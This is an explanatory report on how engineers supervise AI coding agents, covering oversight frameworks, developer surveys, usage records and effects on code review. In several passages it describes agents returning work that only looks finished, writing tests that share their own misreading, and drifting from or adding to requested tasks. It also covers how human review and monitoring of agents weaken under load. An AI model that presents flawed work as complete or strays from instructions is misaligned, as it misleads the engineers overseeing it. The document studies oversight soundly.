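# Engineers as supervisors of AI agents: job design, skills and the evidence on human oversight

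## What does it mean for an engineer to orchestrate and interpret AI agents?

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out a multi-step task using tools, for example to edit files and run commands. A software engineer can describe a change in a few sentences of English, leave the agent to work for an hour, and come back to a change that is finished or only looks finished. The engineer then spends time deciding what to ask for, following the work, checking the result and explaining it to colleagues who will depend on it. Directing, watching, checking, correcting and stopping an agent is usually called oversight.

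Delegation of this kind has gone furthest in software, and most of the evidence comes from there. Mistakes are also easier to find and correct in software, because running a program again costs almost nothing, a team can usually undo a bad change, and any colleague can read the whole product as text. Engineers who design bridges or chemical plants have fewer of these advantages, so results from programmers may overstate how well delegation would work in other kinds of engineering.

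### From instruction to finished change

A coding agent is a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) connected to a program that lets it search files, change them, run commands and read the output. *How Claude Code works*, the AI company Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, divides the agent's work into gathering context, taking action and verifying results, three phases that blend together. In an example from Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, a user asks for a like button, and the agent reads the existing code, makes the edit, runs the tests and returns something it "believes works". The cycle stops when Claude, the model inside the agent, judges that the task is complete or that it needs more information, so the system that did the work is also the first to judge whether it is finished.

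The automated tests in that cycle are short programs that run a piece of the software and compare the result with the expected answer. A test might put two £5 items in a shopping cart and check that the total is £10. These tests are quick enough for an agent to run hundreds of them after every edit, but they cover only what somebody thought to check. If the agent writes both the code and the tests, it can misread the task in the same way in both, and the tests will pass even though the code is wrong.

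Most teams keep their shared code on a platform such as GitHub. To change it, an engineer first creates a branch, a separate version of the code that can be edited without affecting the shared one, and saves the edits there in batches called commits. The engineer then opens a pull request, a proposal to add those changes to the shared code. In code review, a colleague reads the proposal, comments on it, asks for corrections, and approves or rejects it. Teams worked this way long before they had AI agents, and they assumed that one person had written and understood the code before a second person reviewed it. When an agent writes the code, the reviewer may be the first person to read it.

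Agents now also handle most of the surrounding routine work. In Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks*, a training unit on GitHub's agent, the engineer assigns the agent an issue, which is a written request for a fix or a feature. The agent creates a branch, opens a draft pull request and starts work in an environment on GitHub's infrastructure. It adds commits and posts status messages in the pull request as it works, then requests the engineer's review at the end. If the engineer starts from a typed prompt instead, the agent works on a branch by default, according to GitHub, and the engineer can check and redirect the work before any pull request exists.

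Engineers can check an agent's work at the end by reviewing a pull request. They can also check it along the way through permission prompts, where the agent stops and asks them to approve a single action, such as deleting a file or installing a package. Some tools add a check at the start. In *The future of agentic coding*, the software engineer Addy Osmani (2026) describes Google's agent Jules, which presents a plan and waits for approval before it edits anything. Osmani also describes the web version of Claude Code, which runs in a sandbox, a closed environment that restricts the agent's access to files and the network, partly to reduce the number of permission prompts. Fewer prompts mean fewer interruptions for the engineer, but also fewer chances to notice that something is going wrong.

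### One payment feature, three arrangements

Suppose an online shop wants to take card payments.

In the oldest arrangement, the engineer writes the code. The engineer reads the payment company's documentation, decides what happens when a bank declines a card, writes the form the customer sees and the server code behind it, tests both, and opens a pull request. This is slow, but by the end the engineer knows why the code looks as it does and can remember some of the alternatives that did not work.

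With an assistant that suggests lines, the engineer types the start of a function, the assistant proposes the rest, and the engineer accepts, edits or rejects it. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* lists creating the branch, writing the commit messages, opening the pull request and getting a review as steps that stay manual. The engineer checks the code a few lines at a time, while the problem is still fresh. Some engineers will accept suggestions too quickly, but they have at least had each line in front of them.

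An engineer who instead delegates the whole task writes a paragraph ("let customers pay by card, handle declined cards, send a receipt") and later receives a pull request with perhaps nine hundred changed lines in a dozen files. Suppose the new code charges a customer twice if the customer clicks "Pay" twice on a slow connection. An engineer writing that function by hand would quite likely have wondered what a second click should do. The engineer who delegated has to think of that question unprompted, while reading code that looks complete and passes its tests. An error like this, which passes the available tests and gives no visible sign of failure, is a silent defect.

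Engineers can delegate to agents to different degrees, and Osmani names the two ends of the range. A *conductor* works with one agent at a time, in real time, and looks at each output before asking for the next. An *orchestrator* sets goals for several agents and lets them work unattended and in parallel. For the payment feature, a conductor would build the server code with the agent's help, then the customer's form, then the tests. An orchestrator would give each of those jobs to a different agent, do something else, and come back to review three pull requests and fit them together.

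According to Osmani, a conductor is busy nearly all the time the AI is working, while an orchestrator works mostly at the start, writing a good description of the task, and at the end, reviewing the result. Much of a conductor's exchange with the agent disappears when the session ends, whereas an orchestrator's agents leave branches, commits and pull requests that the rest of the team can inspect. Osmani adds that engineers can switch between the roles or combine them. An engineer may work through a tricky algorithm with one agent while another runs in the background, and an orchestrator whose agent gets stuck may have to go back to conducting for a while.

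Engineers may not be able to leave an agent alone between assigning a long task and reviewing the result. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on how the company's own researchers use coding agents, found that more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had involved at least one human intervention over the preceding six months. Many of these tasks would presumably have failed if no one had intervened.

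### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

Three common phrases describe a person's role in the loop, the cycle in which a system takes in information, chooses an action, acts and registers the result. A person is *in the loop* when the system cannot take the next step without that person's approval. A person *on the loop* watches a system that proceeds by itself, and can step in or stop it. With the person *out of the loop*, the system acts and nobody can intervene before the action takes effect.

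In the payment example, an engineer who must approve every command is in the loop, while one who glances at a dashboard as three agents work is on the loop. If the finished code goes live automatically and nobody checks it before a customer finds a double charge, humans are out of the loop. These positions are often combined. Osmani's orchestrator is on the loop while the agents work and in the loop when a pull request comes up for approval, which is roughly what he means when he writes that orchestration "changes the human's position in the loop".

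Automation researchers also use "out of the loop" to describe an operator who is still at the controls but has lost track of what the system is doing. Someone who approves each request without understanding it is formally in the loop but out of it in this sense. Overload can cause this, as can automation complacency, the habit of checking a system less than its real error rate warrants.

In *The Control Room for Agentic AI*, an article from the Swedish research institute RISE, the AI researcher Laurynas Adomaitis describes an experiment in which several agents spent two weeks trying to build a sizeable piece of software almost from nothing. When every step had to pass full validation, the system got stuck in loops. It produced a result only once the agents could submit code that was 95 percent correct and fix the rest later. This is one experiment, described in an interview without a count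 of the remaining defects. The result makes it plausible that strict checking at every step can hold up the work, and that teams will feel pressure to move people from in the loop to on the loop.

### Two roles without settled titles

An orchestrator is an engineer who divides work among agents, sets their goals and limits, and decides what to accept. An *interpreter* is an engineer who works out what agents did and why, and explains it to those who must rely on it. The same person often does both in one afternoon. Orchestrating the payment feature means deciding how to split it up and whether to merge the three pull requests. Interpreting starts when the finance department wants to know what happens to a refund on an expired card, or a security auditor asks where the card numbers go. An engineer who had written the code could answer from memory, but when agents wrote it, someone has to reconstruct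 the answer.

Neither "orchestrator" nor "interpreter" is a settled job title. "Orchestrator" is fairly widely used, while "interpreter" is a label for work that engineers do under other names. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026), a paper on steering agents through written specifications, does not coin a title because several are in circulation and the vocabulary is not stable. The paper repeats a forecast that the most productive developers will be those who coordinate a fleet of agents, and that performance measures will count agents coordinated instead of lines produced. Such a measure would reward engineers for the number of agents they orchestrate and would not count interpreting at all.

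There is more agreement about how the work is changing than about what to call it. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) describes people moving into supervisory roles in which they define goals, evaluate outcomes and intervene when necessary. It connects this to older research on automation, a field in which the engineer Thomas Sheridan had long before described such an arrangement as supervisory control. In *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026), Ina Schieferdecker writes that the engineer's contribution is shifting from writing code by hand towards specifying precisely what a system should do, designing its architecture and verifying the result. *Human-AI Collaboration and the Transformation of Software Engineering Work* (2026) also describes engineers moving from writing code to orchestrating, and concludes that they must become stronger reviewers of what AI produces.

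The RISE article comes closest to describing the engineer as an interpreter. It argues that once agents produce the work, the scarce resource is how fast a person can understand, evaluate and redirect it, and it lists "interpreting partial results" among the things that may become more important for people. Sverker Janson, who directs the institute's Center for Applied AI, had seven agent terminals open at the time of the interview. Adomaitis complained that, with this way of working, the screen doesn't show what each agent is doing, how far it has got or how its work relates to the others'.

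### How far delegation has gone

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) of 18 November, its second report with that main title, subtitled "The jagged frontier", estimated how often agents complete, without human help, the tasks that the company's researchers give them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Better agents may not explain all of the increase. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegate. People who learn which tasks an agent can do will raise its success rate by choosing better. Success rates also varied widely by type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training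 runs for problems, but on 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs and serves models.

According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents at OpenAI ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, and more than two thirds of researchers had average daily peaks of at least four agents at once. That is about 46 hours of agent activity a day for each researcher, far more than anyone could watch as it happens. OpenAI's staff are hardly typical engineers, but agent use is growing elsewhere too. GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026) reports that more than 40% of the 110 million pull requests in September 2026 began with an agent's first draft, up from 17% in March. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) points out that these numbers count activity, so they don't show whether the software is any good.

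A 46% success rate means that 54% of those tasks either failed or needed help. Some failures are obvious, because the program crashes or the agent reports that it is stuck. Others are submitted as tidy pull requests, and the supervisor can detect them only by checking. Oversight therefore depends on whether people can reliably check work they did not do.

In a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, only 26% were very confident that they understand AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). The survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review and has an interest in the result. The survey measured confidence, so it doesn't show whether that 26% would catch the double charge more often than the rest.

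## What does a supervising engineer do during a delegated task?

Supervising an agent has much in common with using automatic controls to run a power plant or fly an aircraft, work that researchers described decades ago.

### Sheridan's five stages

*Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a 1983 expert meeting for the US National Research Council, compares overseeing computers that control machines to managing staff. A manager gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. The more capable the staff, the less the manager needs to get involved.

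Sheridan and Hennessy divided the supervisor's work into a cycle of five steps. *Planning* means deciding what the computer should do and when it should stop. *Instructing*, which Sheridan also called *teaching*, means programming that plan into the computer. *Monitoring* means watching the process and making small adjustments while the computer runs. *Intervening* means stopping a task, starting a new one or taking over by hand in an emergency. *Learning* means using the experience to improve the next plan.

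Three loops connect these steps at different speeds. The fastest stays within monitoring, as when a chemical plant operator slightly adjusts a temperature setting while watching the gauges and sees the effect almost at once. The second leads from intervening back to instructing. If the reaction runs too hot, for example, the operator may stop it and program a gentler heating schedule. The slowest runs from learning to planning, as when the plant changes its procedure for the next batch.

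Sheridan didn't treat the list as final. In an essay published by the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, he lists six functions, with diagnosing problems as its own function. He also writes that no single model covers every kind of supervision.

### Seven stages for coding agents

Sheridan's stages may not fit coding agents, because a coding agent chooses its own route to a goal, while an autopilot follows the settings a pilot gives it. *The Work Behind Delegation* studied 19 developers with at least three years' experience, who each brought a task from a real project, such as fixing order bugs in a trading system. They worked with their usual agents for about 40 minutes while thinking aloud, then drew diagrams of how they supervise. The paper derives seven stages from the diagrams and recordings.

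| Stage | What the developer does | What comes next |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Writes down the goal, limits, success criteria and approach, and revises them | Monitor or Wait |
| Monitor | Follows the agent's reasoning, commands and file changes as they appear | Review, or back to Plan if something is fundamentally wrong |
| Wait | Leaves the agent running and does something else | Monitor or Review |
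| Review | Compares the finished work with what they wanted | Teach, Manual Fix or the next task |
| Teach | Prompts the agent again with a correction | Monitor or Wait, then Review |
| Manual Fix | Corrects the work by hand | Review |
| Update Assets (optional) | Records a lesson in a file or tool that will guide later work | Plan for the next task |

Planning and the first round of teaching happen together because an agent can act on ordinary language. Sheridan's operator decided how to run a process and then translated that decision into commands for the computer. A developer's plan, written in everyday words, also serves as the agent's instructions. One participant said that "the planning itself was the teaching". This saves a step, but translating a plan into commands probably also gave the operator a chance to notice what was missing from it. Developers partly make up for losing that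 check by going over the plan several times before any code changes, often with criticism from the agent or another AI. Teaching is still a separate stage only when the developer corrects the agent after a review.

Review became a separate stage because developers treated judging the finished work as a different activity from watching it take shape. Sheridan included both in monitoring, which makes sense when an operator can compare a gauge reading, such as temperature, with its target at any moment. Half-written code has no equivalent measurement. Plans also leave things out, and the agent fills the gaps with guesses that developers may not see until the work is finished. Developers therefore check in more than one way, such as by running the tests and then trying the feature themselves.

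Waiting is also new. An agent may work for long enough that the developer turns to another task or, as one participant reported, to YouTube. Developers drew waiting as a stage of supervision, which stretches the term a little, and they often switched between watching and waiting during a single run.

When developers find a fault in review, they either explain it to the agent or fix it by hand, usually because fixing it themselves is quicker. Sheridan and Hennessy noticed a similar choice among machine operators, who at some point prefer to do a job themselves if they don't trust the automation. They added that this depends on how trustworthy the system seems, which may differ from how trustworthy it is.

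The learning Sheridan described took place mostly in the supervisor's head. Developers now write some of what they learn in instruction files and project documents, so an agent can use a lesson that the engineer has forgotten.

The researchers had explained Sheridan's stages to the participants before they drew their diagrams, so some of the resemblance between the two schemes may come from that explanation. The 40-minute sessions also can't show how people supervise an agent over several days.

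### One repair, from plan to instruction file

Suppose the double charge from the payment example reaches real customers, and an engineer at the online shop delegates the repair to an agent.

The plan describes the problem, sets a criterion for success (two clicks lead to one charge) and warns against changing the refund code. The engineer asks the agent to look for gaps in the plan. The agent asks whether a customer may deliberately buy the same item twice within a minute. The engineer hadn't thought of that and adds it to the criteria.

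The agent starts work, and the engineer reads a colleague's pull request. Ten minutes later, the agent's log shows it has opened the refund code. The engineer sends it a reminder without stopping the run, then returns to the pull request.

The finished change turns the "Pay" button grey after the first click. All the tests pass, and when the engineer double-clicks, the shop takes one payment. The engineer then tests a case the tests don't cover by cutting the connection just after the click, reloading the page and paying again. The shop charges the card twice, so the engineer rejects the change.

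In a follow-up prompt, the engineer explains that blocking the button isn't enough and asks for each order to carry a unique number, so that the payment company can recognise a repeated request. The agent makes the change. A dropped connection now leads to one charge, and a deliberate second order goes through. But a customer who retries sees the message "Duplicate transaction key". The engineer changes this by hand to "You have already paid for this order", which is quicker than describing the problem, and runs the tests again.

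Before moving on, the engineer adds two sentences to the project's instruction file, which the agent reads at the start of each task: "Any code that moves money must be safe to run twice. Test it with a dropped connection." The next task concerns refunds, so both instructions will apply.

The engineer found the fault only by thinking of the dropped connection, and nothing in the seven stages guarantees that anyone will think of it. The framework describes how developers organise supervision but doesn't measure which ways of organising it catch the most errors, which the researchers leave to later studies.

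### What developers find hard, and what they do about it

The second part of *The Work Behind Delegation* draws on posts collected from three Reddit developer forums between May and August 2026. The researchers used a language model to find threads about supervision and analysed the 102 with the most material, which held 12,912 comments. All but six threads came from forums devoted to Claude Code or to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so enthusiasts are probably overrepresented. In an initial sample of 30 threads, the researchers marked 366 passages about review and 73 about monitoring. These counts reflect what people chose to write about, which may differ from how they spend their time.

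Three demands came up at several stages. Developers have to keep the work in line with their intent, because agents change the criteria along the way, add things nobody requested, or build on their own earlier assumptions. Repeated corrections can make this worse, since each round gives the agent more of its own work to build on. Developers also have to enforce standards in code that already works, for example by looking for duplicated or unused parts. And they need to keep understanding a codebase they no longer write themselves. Some read along while the agent works, and one still writes the difficult architectural parts by hand.

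The researchers also found that developers put more effort into the plan so that they can put less into watching and correcting the agent. They list the files the agent may change and the things it must not touch, or define when the task is done (for example, when one test passes and nothing outside one file has changed). Some have two models write competing plans, or ask the agent to interview them until it has no more questions.

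Developers also pass some of the supervision to other agents. One agent may check whether another is stuck, or send faulty work back until it passes. Some developers choose a reviewing agent from a different company because they expect models from the same source to miss the same problems. Others run separate reviews for security, missing tests and needless complexity, since a single review of everything tends to produce vague advice. A person may then review whatever is left.

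The third strategy is to turn repeated corrections into files and programs that can be reused. One developer keeps a file of every mistake the agent has made. Another, tired of writing the same review comments, built an automatic check for the problem. Several use *hooks*, small programs that run at a set point in the agent's work. An agent may give little weight to an instruction file when it has a lot of other text to process, but a hook still runs every time. In the payment example, a hook could run a dropped-connection test after each change to the payment code, so the engineer wouldn't have to rely on the agent following the written rule.

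These strategies can leave engineers without the understanding of the code that they need. An engineer who writes a tight plan, leaves the agent alone and has a second agent review the result may read very little of the code. One developer guards against this by periodically rewriting a risky function without the agent. The success stories in these threads are self-reported, and nobody in the study measured whether heavier planning reduced later corrections.

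### Four forms of oversight and four shortcuts

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) describes how developers cope when they can't check everything. It is based on interviews in July and August 2025 with 17 developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The paper describes four forms of oversight. *A priori control* is the use of settings and standing instructions put in place before the agent receives a task, such as a list of things it may never delete. In *co-planning*, the developer and the agent work out an approach together and break the task into small pieces. *Real-time monitoring* means watching the agent and stepping in while it works, and *post hoc review* means checking the result afterwards.

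The seven-stage framework begins with a plan for a particular task, so it puts less emphasis on controls set in advance. A setting chosen weeks earlier may determine how much damage an agent can do during the task. Some interviewees spent a lot of time on these settings. Others kept the defaults, and one had little choice because another team had set up the agent.

The developers rarely monitored agents in real time. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was because the developers delegated small tasks, which the agents finished quickly. That explanation may not apply to longer runs. Developers who did notice an agent going astray sometimes found that redirecting it didn't help, so they stopped it, rewrote the prompt and started again.

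The engineers discussed review more than any other form of oversight, and it was hard work. They had to understand a lot of code they hadn't written. A correction in one place could also bring unnecessary changes elsewhere, so they felt they had to review everything again after each round.

In response, developers took shortcuts. Some checked the agent's plan instead of the code, assuming the agent had followed it. Some took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Others skimmed the code and the agent's summaries for anything odd. Developers tended to trust the agent when the work was unfamiliar. One had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month before, after reading every line and finding that the code "looked legit".

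Any of these shortcuts could have let the first version of the payment repair through. It matched the plan, which mentioned only two clicks, and it passed the tests. The code may well have looked tidy. An engineer new to payments would have had little reason to think of a dropped connection.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, though they initially disagreed among themselves about whether these were coping mechanisms or risky habits. The shortcuts can be both. Skimming is reasonable for a prototype nobody will keep, and some interviewees did adjust how carefully they reviewed to suit the software. One was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a demo, while another read and approved every line in software that was part of a larger system. The interviews can't show how many faults either of them missed.

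### How much independence engineers grant

Usage records provide evidence about supervision that doesn't depend on people's memories. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) draws on records from Claude Code, which asks for approval before each action by default but lets users switch to full auto-approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among those who had reached 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with around 10 sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes by early January 2026, up from less than 25 minutes in late September.

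Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, with experienced users letting the agent work and stepping in when something needs attention. This is plausible because a user who approves every action can object at the prompt and has little need to interrupt. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), which suggests that they had followed at least some of the work.

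The same numbers are consistent with users paying less attention overall. In 17% of interruptions, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in another 7% users had already received enough help, neither of which requires a close look at the code. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more input, and the default settings push new users towards approving each action. The rates for auto-approval and interruption are separate averages, so the users who auto-approve may not be the ones who interrupt.

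The trend may also reflect differences between users rather than an effect of experience. The records cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to auto-approve from the start.

The records don't include how many faulty actions each group stopped or missed, so they can't settle the matter. An increase in interruptions from 5% to 9% could be a big improvement if the extra ones fall on runs that have gone wrong, but it means very little if they mostly fall on slow runs.

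More recent evidence suggests that developers pay less attention to an agent's actions even when they read its code carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Reading the code can't fully make up for this, because an agent can delete data or read a secret key without leaving a trace in the code. Developers who granted more autonomy approved actions without close review more often. So did those who knew of security or privacy incidents, perhaps because heavy users come across more of them. The survey relies on self-reports from an unrepresentative sample, but at least for actions, developers seem to be paying less attention rather than directing it better.

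When engineers pay less attention to an agent, software can still check its actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes a setting that replaces some of the user's approvals with a classifier, an automatic filter that examines each action for signs of danger, such as mass deletion of files, before it runs.

Human involvement also falls as tasks become harder. Anthropic estimated from its customers' use of its models in other products that people had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on highly complex ones. Approving each step becomes impractical when there are many. The agent partly compensates by asking questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Asking helps when the agent has detected that something is unclear, but an agent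 that treats a grey button as a complete solution to double charging has no reason to ask.

Anthropic cautions that people may keep approving individual steps for longer in fields where checking a result takes as much expertise as producing it.

### Where developers refuse

Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, asked 448 developers at Microsoft what they wanted AI to do in their work over the next one to three years, and what they did not want it to handle. The researchers sorted 1,535 responses into five levels by the most autonomy the developer would allow. At the first level, AI has no role. At the second, it makes suggestions, and at the third, it produces work that takes effect only after the developer approves it. At the fourth, AI decides and acts unless the developer vetoes it, and at the fifth, it acts with minimal human involvement. In 74% of responses,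 developers would let AI do at most work that needs their approval. In another 10%, they would let it act subject to a veto, and in 16% they accepted the fifth level.

Developers were most willing to give AI autonomy over testing, security and other quality checks. The odds of accepting a higher level of autonomy were 67% greater for these tasks than for writing code. Compared with writing code, the odds were 58% lower for design and planning, where an early misjudgement can derail a project, and 67% lower for a group of tasks that included mentoring, communication and learning. The willingness to delegate testing is a concern given the habit of treating passed tests as proof, although most respondents still wanted to approve the results.

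Developers who felt more accountable for a task were less willing to let AI produce the work, even if they welcomed its suggestions. One explained that in code review, "marking my approval puts my name on it". Those who saw a task as part of their professional identity were less willing to let AI make decisions without their approval. The odds of letting AI decide rose by 20% for each standard deviation increase in a task's mental demands. This could be a problem, since a task that is tiring to do may also be tiring to check. Developers with more AI experience or a higher tolerance for risk also delegated more decisions, while years in software engineering made no clear difference.

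These associations are modest. The type of work and all the measured traits together explained about 7% of the variation in accepted autonomy. Once the statistical model also included other differences between individual developers, it explained 49%. Wu and colleagues also found more variation between developers than between activities in the autonomy developers already grant. Two engineers on the same team may therefore supervise the same agent differently on the same task.

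Even developers who insist on approving work may lose the ability to judge it. Choudhuri and colleagues use the term *hollow orchestrator* for someone who keeps the title but can no longer follow the work, and so has a veto only in name. An engineer who approves the payment repair after glancing at the plan and the test results is already on the way to becoming one.

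## What happens to workload and code review when agents write most of the code?

An engineer who delegates the payment feature to an agent saves the hours it would have taken to write. Someone still has to read the nine hundred new lines, and in most teams that includes a colleague who didn't request them. Delegation can therefore replace writing work with review work, sometimes for a different person.

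### Less writing, more supervising

Engineers' work began to change before agents could finish whole tasks. In October 2024 and again in April 2025, Vella and Blincoe surveyed professional engineers who used AI assistants (*The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, 2026). The first survey received 158 eligible responses and the second 101, and 95 people answered both. In the second survey, 82% of respondents felt they spent less time writing code when they used an assistant, while 2% felt they spent more.

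Most of the saved time did not go into reviewing and testing. Of the six tasks in the questionnaire, only reviewing code scored above "about the same", and only slightly (3.15 on a five-point scale with 3 as the midpoint). Among people who answered both times, there was a modest shift towards checking. Their average rating for reviewing, testing and debugging exceeded their average for designing, writing and refactoring by 0.26 points the first time and 0.53 the second, a statistically significant increase.

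Vella and Blincoe suspect the usual list of tasks misses part of the work. Someone who rejects a suggestion halfway through a function has checked some code, but may not count that as code review. The researchers propose a new category, *supervisory engineering work*, for directing the AI, evaluating its output and correcting its errors. It overlaps with the stages of supervision that developers drew in *The Work Behind Delegation*, although Vella and Blincoe's study asked engineers where their time went and didn't watch them work. Nobody measured how many hours the new category takes.

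In both questionnaires, 84% of respondents said AI had made them more productive, but their ratings of the experience of working with it were more mixed. On scales where higher is better, the average rating for feedback loops (how quickly and effectively engineers get and use feedback on their work) improved from 3.73 to 3.95. The rating for cognitive load, the mental effort a task takes, worsened from 3.74 to 3.60, and the rating for flow, or uninterrupted concentration, worsened from 3.54 to 3.36. The share of respondents who said AI had made at least one of these worse rose from 14% to 27%, and flow was the most common complaint. One engineer described having "less 'in the zone' time" because they constantly switched contexts while the AI produced code.

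Vella and Blincoe call this combination a "productivity-experience paradox", which is a strong term for these data. The declines in flow and cognitive load weren't statistically significant, and both averages stayed above the midpoint, so respondents on average still thought AI helped with both. The survey left out engineers who had given up on AI tools, which probably makes the results look too favorable. The answers also predate today's agents. An agent that works alone for an hour might give an engineer an hour without interruptions, or the engineer might use that time to start three more agents and switch between all four.

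### One company's attempt to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business software company emailed its engineers a target of doubling productivity within twelve months by using AI. The company measured productivity by the number of pull requests merged per engineer per month (merging a pull request adds its changes to the shared code). It paid for AI coding tools and did not limit their use. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies the company's records from January 2024 to April 2026, covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. By the end of that period, the company was labelling about 90% of new pull requests as AI-written.

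He and colleagues compared each developer's output with their own earlier output, because early adopters were already producing far more than other developers before they used AI. They then subtracted the change in output among developers whose AI use stayed the same, because much else changed at the company during those 28 months and could also have raised output.

A developer might open 20 pull requests a month before starting to use AI in September and 26 a month afterwards, a gain of six. If colleagues whose AI use didn't change went from 20 to 22 over the same months, two of the six probably came from something else, such as a busy season, so the estimated effect of AI is four extra pull requests a month. Economists call this a *difference-in-differences* design. It is *staggered* when people start at different times, as they did here, so the researchers could line developers up by the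 month each one started instead of using a single date for everyone.

The method assumes that, without AI, the developer would have followed the same trend as those colleagues. The evidence fits this assumption fairly well, since adopters showed no upward trend relative to their colleagues in the months before they started using AI. But a developer who decides to try AI may also start working harder that month, and the design can't separate the two effects.

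Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. In the main estimate, developers' own use of AI accounts for a factor of about 1.5. The rest of the increase came in early 2026 and affected all developers at once, and the researchers can't tell how much of it also came from AI, for example through better models. Estimates of the average gain from adopting AI ranged from about 14% to 42% depending on the statistical method, and those from the two most cautious methods weren't clearly different from zero.

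The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers don't seem to have met such a target by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. Reviewers had more pull requests to read and more code in each.

### Where the extra pull requests went

The company's pull requests increased 3.1-fold, because each developer produced about twice as many and more developers contributed. The number of reviewers increased only 1.5-fold, so pull requests per reviewer doubled.

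Over the same period, the share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share with a *substantive* human review, which He and colleagues define as one that includes a written comment, fell from about 39% to about 21%. These are simple before-and-after figures. Comparing developers can't show what caused the changes, because the company introduced automated review for everyone at about the same time.

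The table below converts the percentages into numbers of pull requests, starting from 100 in early 2025. It assumes that the percentages and the volume share the same starting point.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89 | about 211 |
| With a written comment from a person | 39 | about 65 |
| Reviewed by no person | 11 | about 99 |
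| Reviewed by AI | 19 | about 260 |

People reviewed more pull requests than before and wrote comments on more of them. But the number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. How much this matters depends partly on how many errors the automated reviewers catch.

Most of the additional human reviews were approvals without a comment. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. This suggests that reviewers read some of the code less carefully, since they had far more of it to review but commented hardly any more. It doesn't prove neglect, because a reviewer may read good code carefully and have nothing to say about it.

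Pull requests that got a substantive review also took longer to merge. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of them took at least 63 hours from first edit to merge. That figure peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The company's overall times recovered anyway because a smaller share of pull requests got a substantive review. AI-written pull requests spent about 20% longer in human review than others of similar size by the same author in the same month. They were no less likely to get a human review, though, so the company seems to have reduced its checking of all code, not only code written by agents.

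Reviewers at a much larger company describe similar pressure. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a multinational software company and surveyed 2,590 more in July and August 2026. The median respondent spent six to ten hours a week on review. Among those who compared their work with the time before AI-assisted coding, 71% said their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. More than half (56%) put more effort into checking that a pull request solves the right problem.

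If software catches untidy names and missing checks, reviewers can spend their time on questions that need knowledge of the business, such as what should happen when a customer clicks "Pay" twice. But the interviews suggest that reviewers have also moved to higher-level concerns because they no longer have time for the details. Newman and colleagues report fatigue, shallow reviews and skipped reviews. A reviewer who discusses the design of the payment code but doesn't read the function that charges the card may miss a double charge.

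### Does automated review lighten the load?

There is only weak evidence that letting AI do more of the reviewing reduces the load on people. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, developers who used AI for review reported no less difficulty keeping up with the volume of pull requests than those who did not. This is only a correlation, and developers with the longest queues may have been the most likely to try AI review.

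*Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) comes closer to a causal answer. It uses a difference-in-differences design to study open-source projects that adopted the AI reviewer GitHub released in February 2025. Maintainers, who look after a project and decide which changes to accept, received sharply more pull requests and had more review work. People later submitted fewer pull requests, but automated accounts kept submitting more. Review of human pull requests became more efficient, while review of those from automated accounts took longer.

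One plausible explanation is that quick feedback makes it easier to contribute, so projects attract more contributions, and a person must still make the final decision on each. Most of the automated accounts in the study were programs that make routine changes by fixed rules, such as updating a component to its latest version. Agents that write new features may affect maintainers differently.

### Reverts, fixes and what they miss

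He and colleagues looked at what happened after pull requests had merged and found very little sign that more faulty code gets through when people review less.

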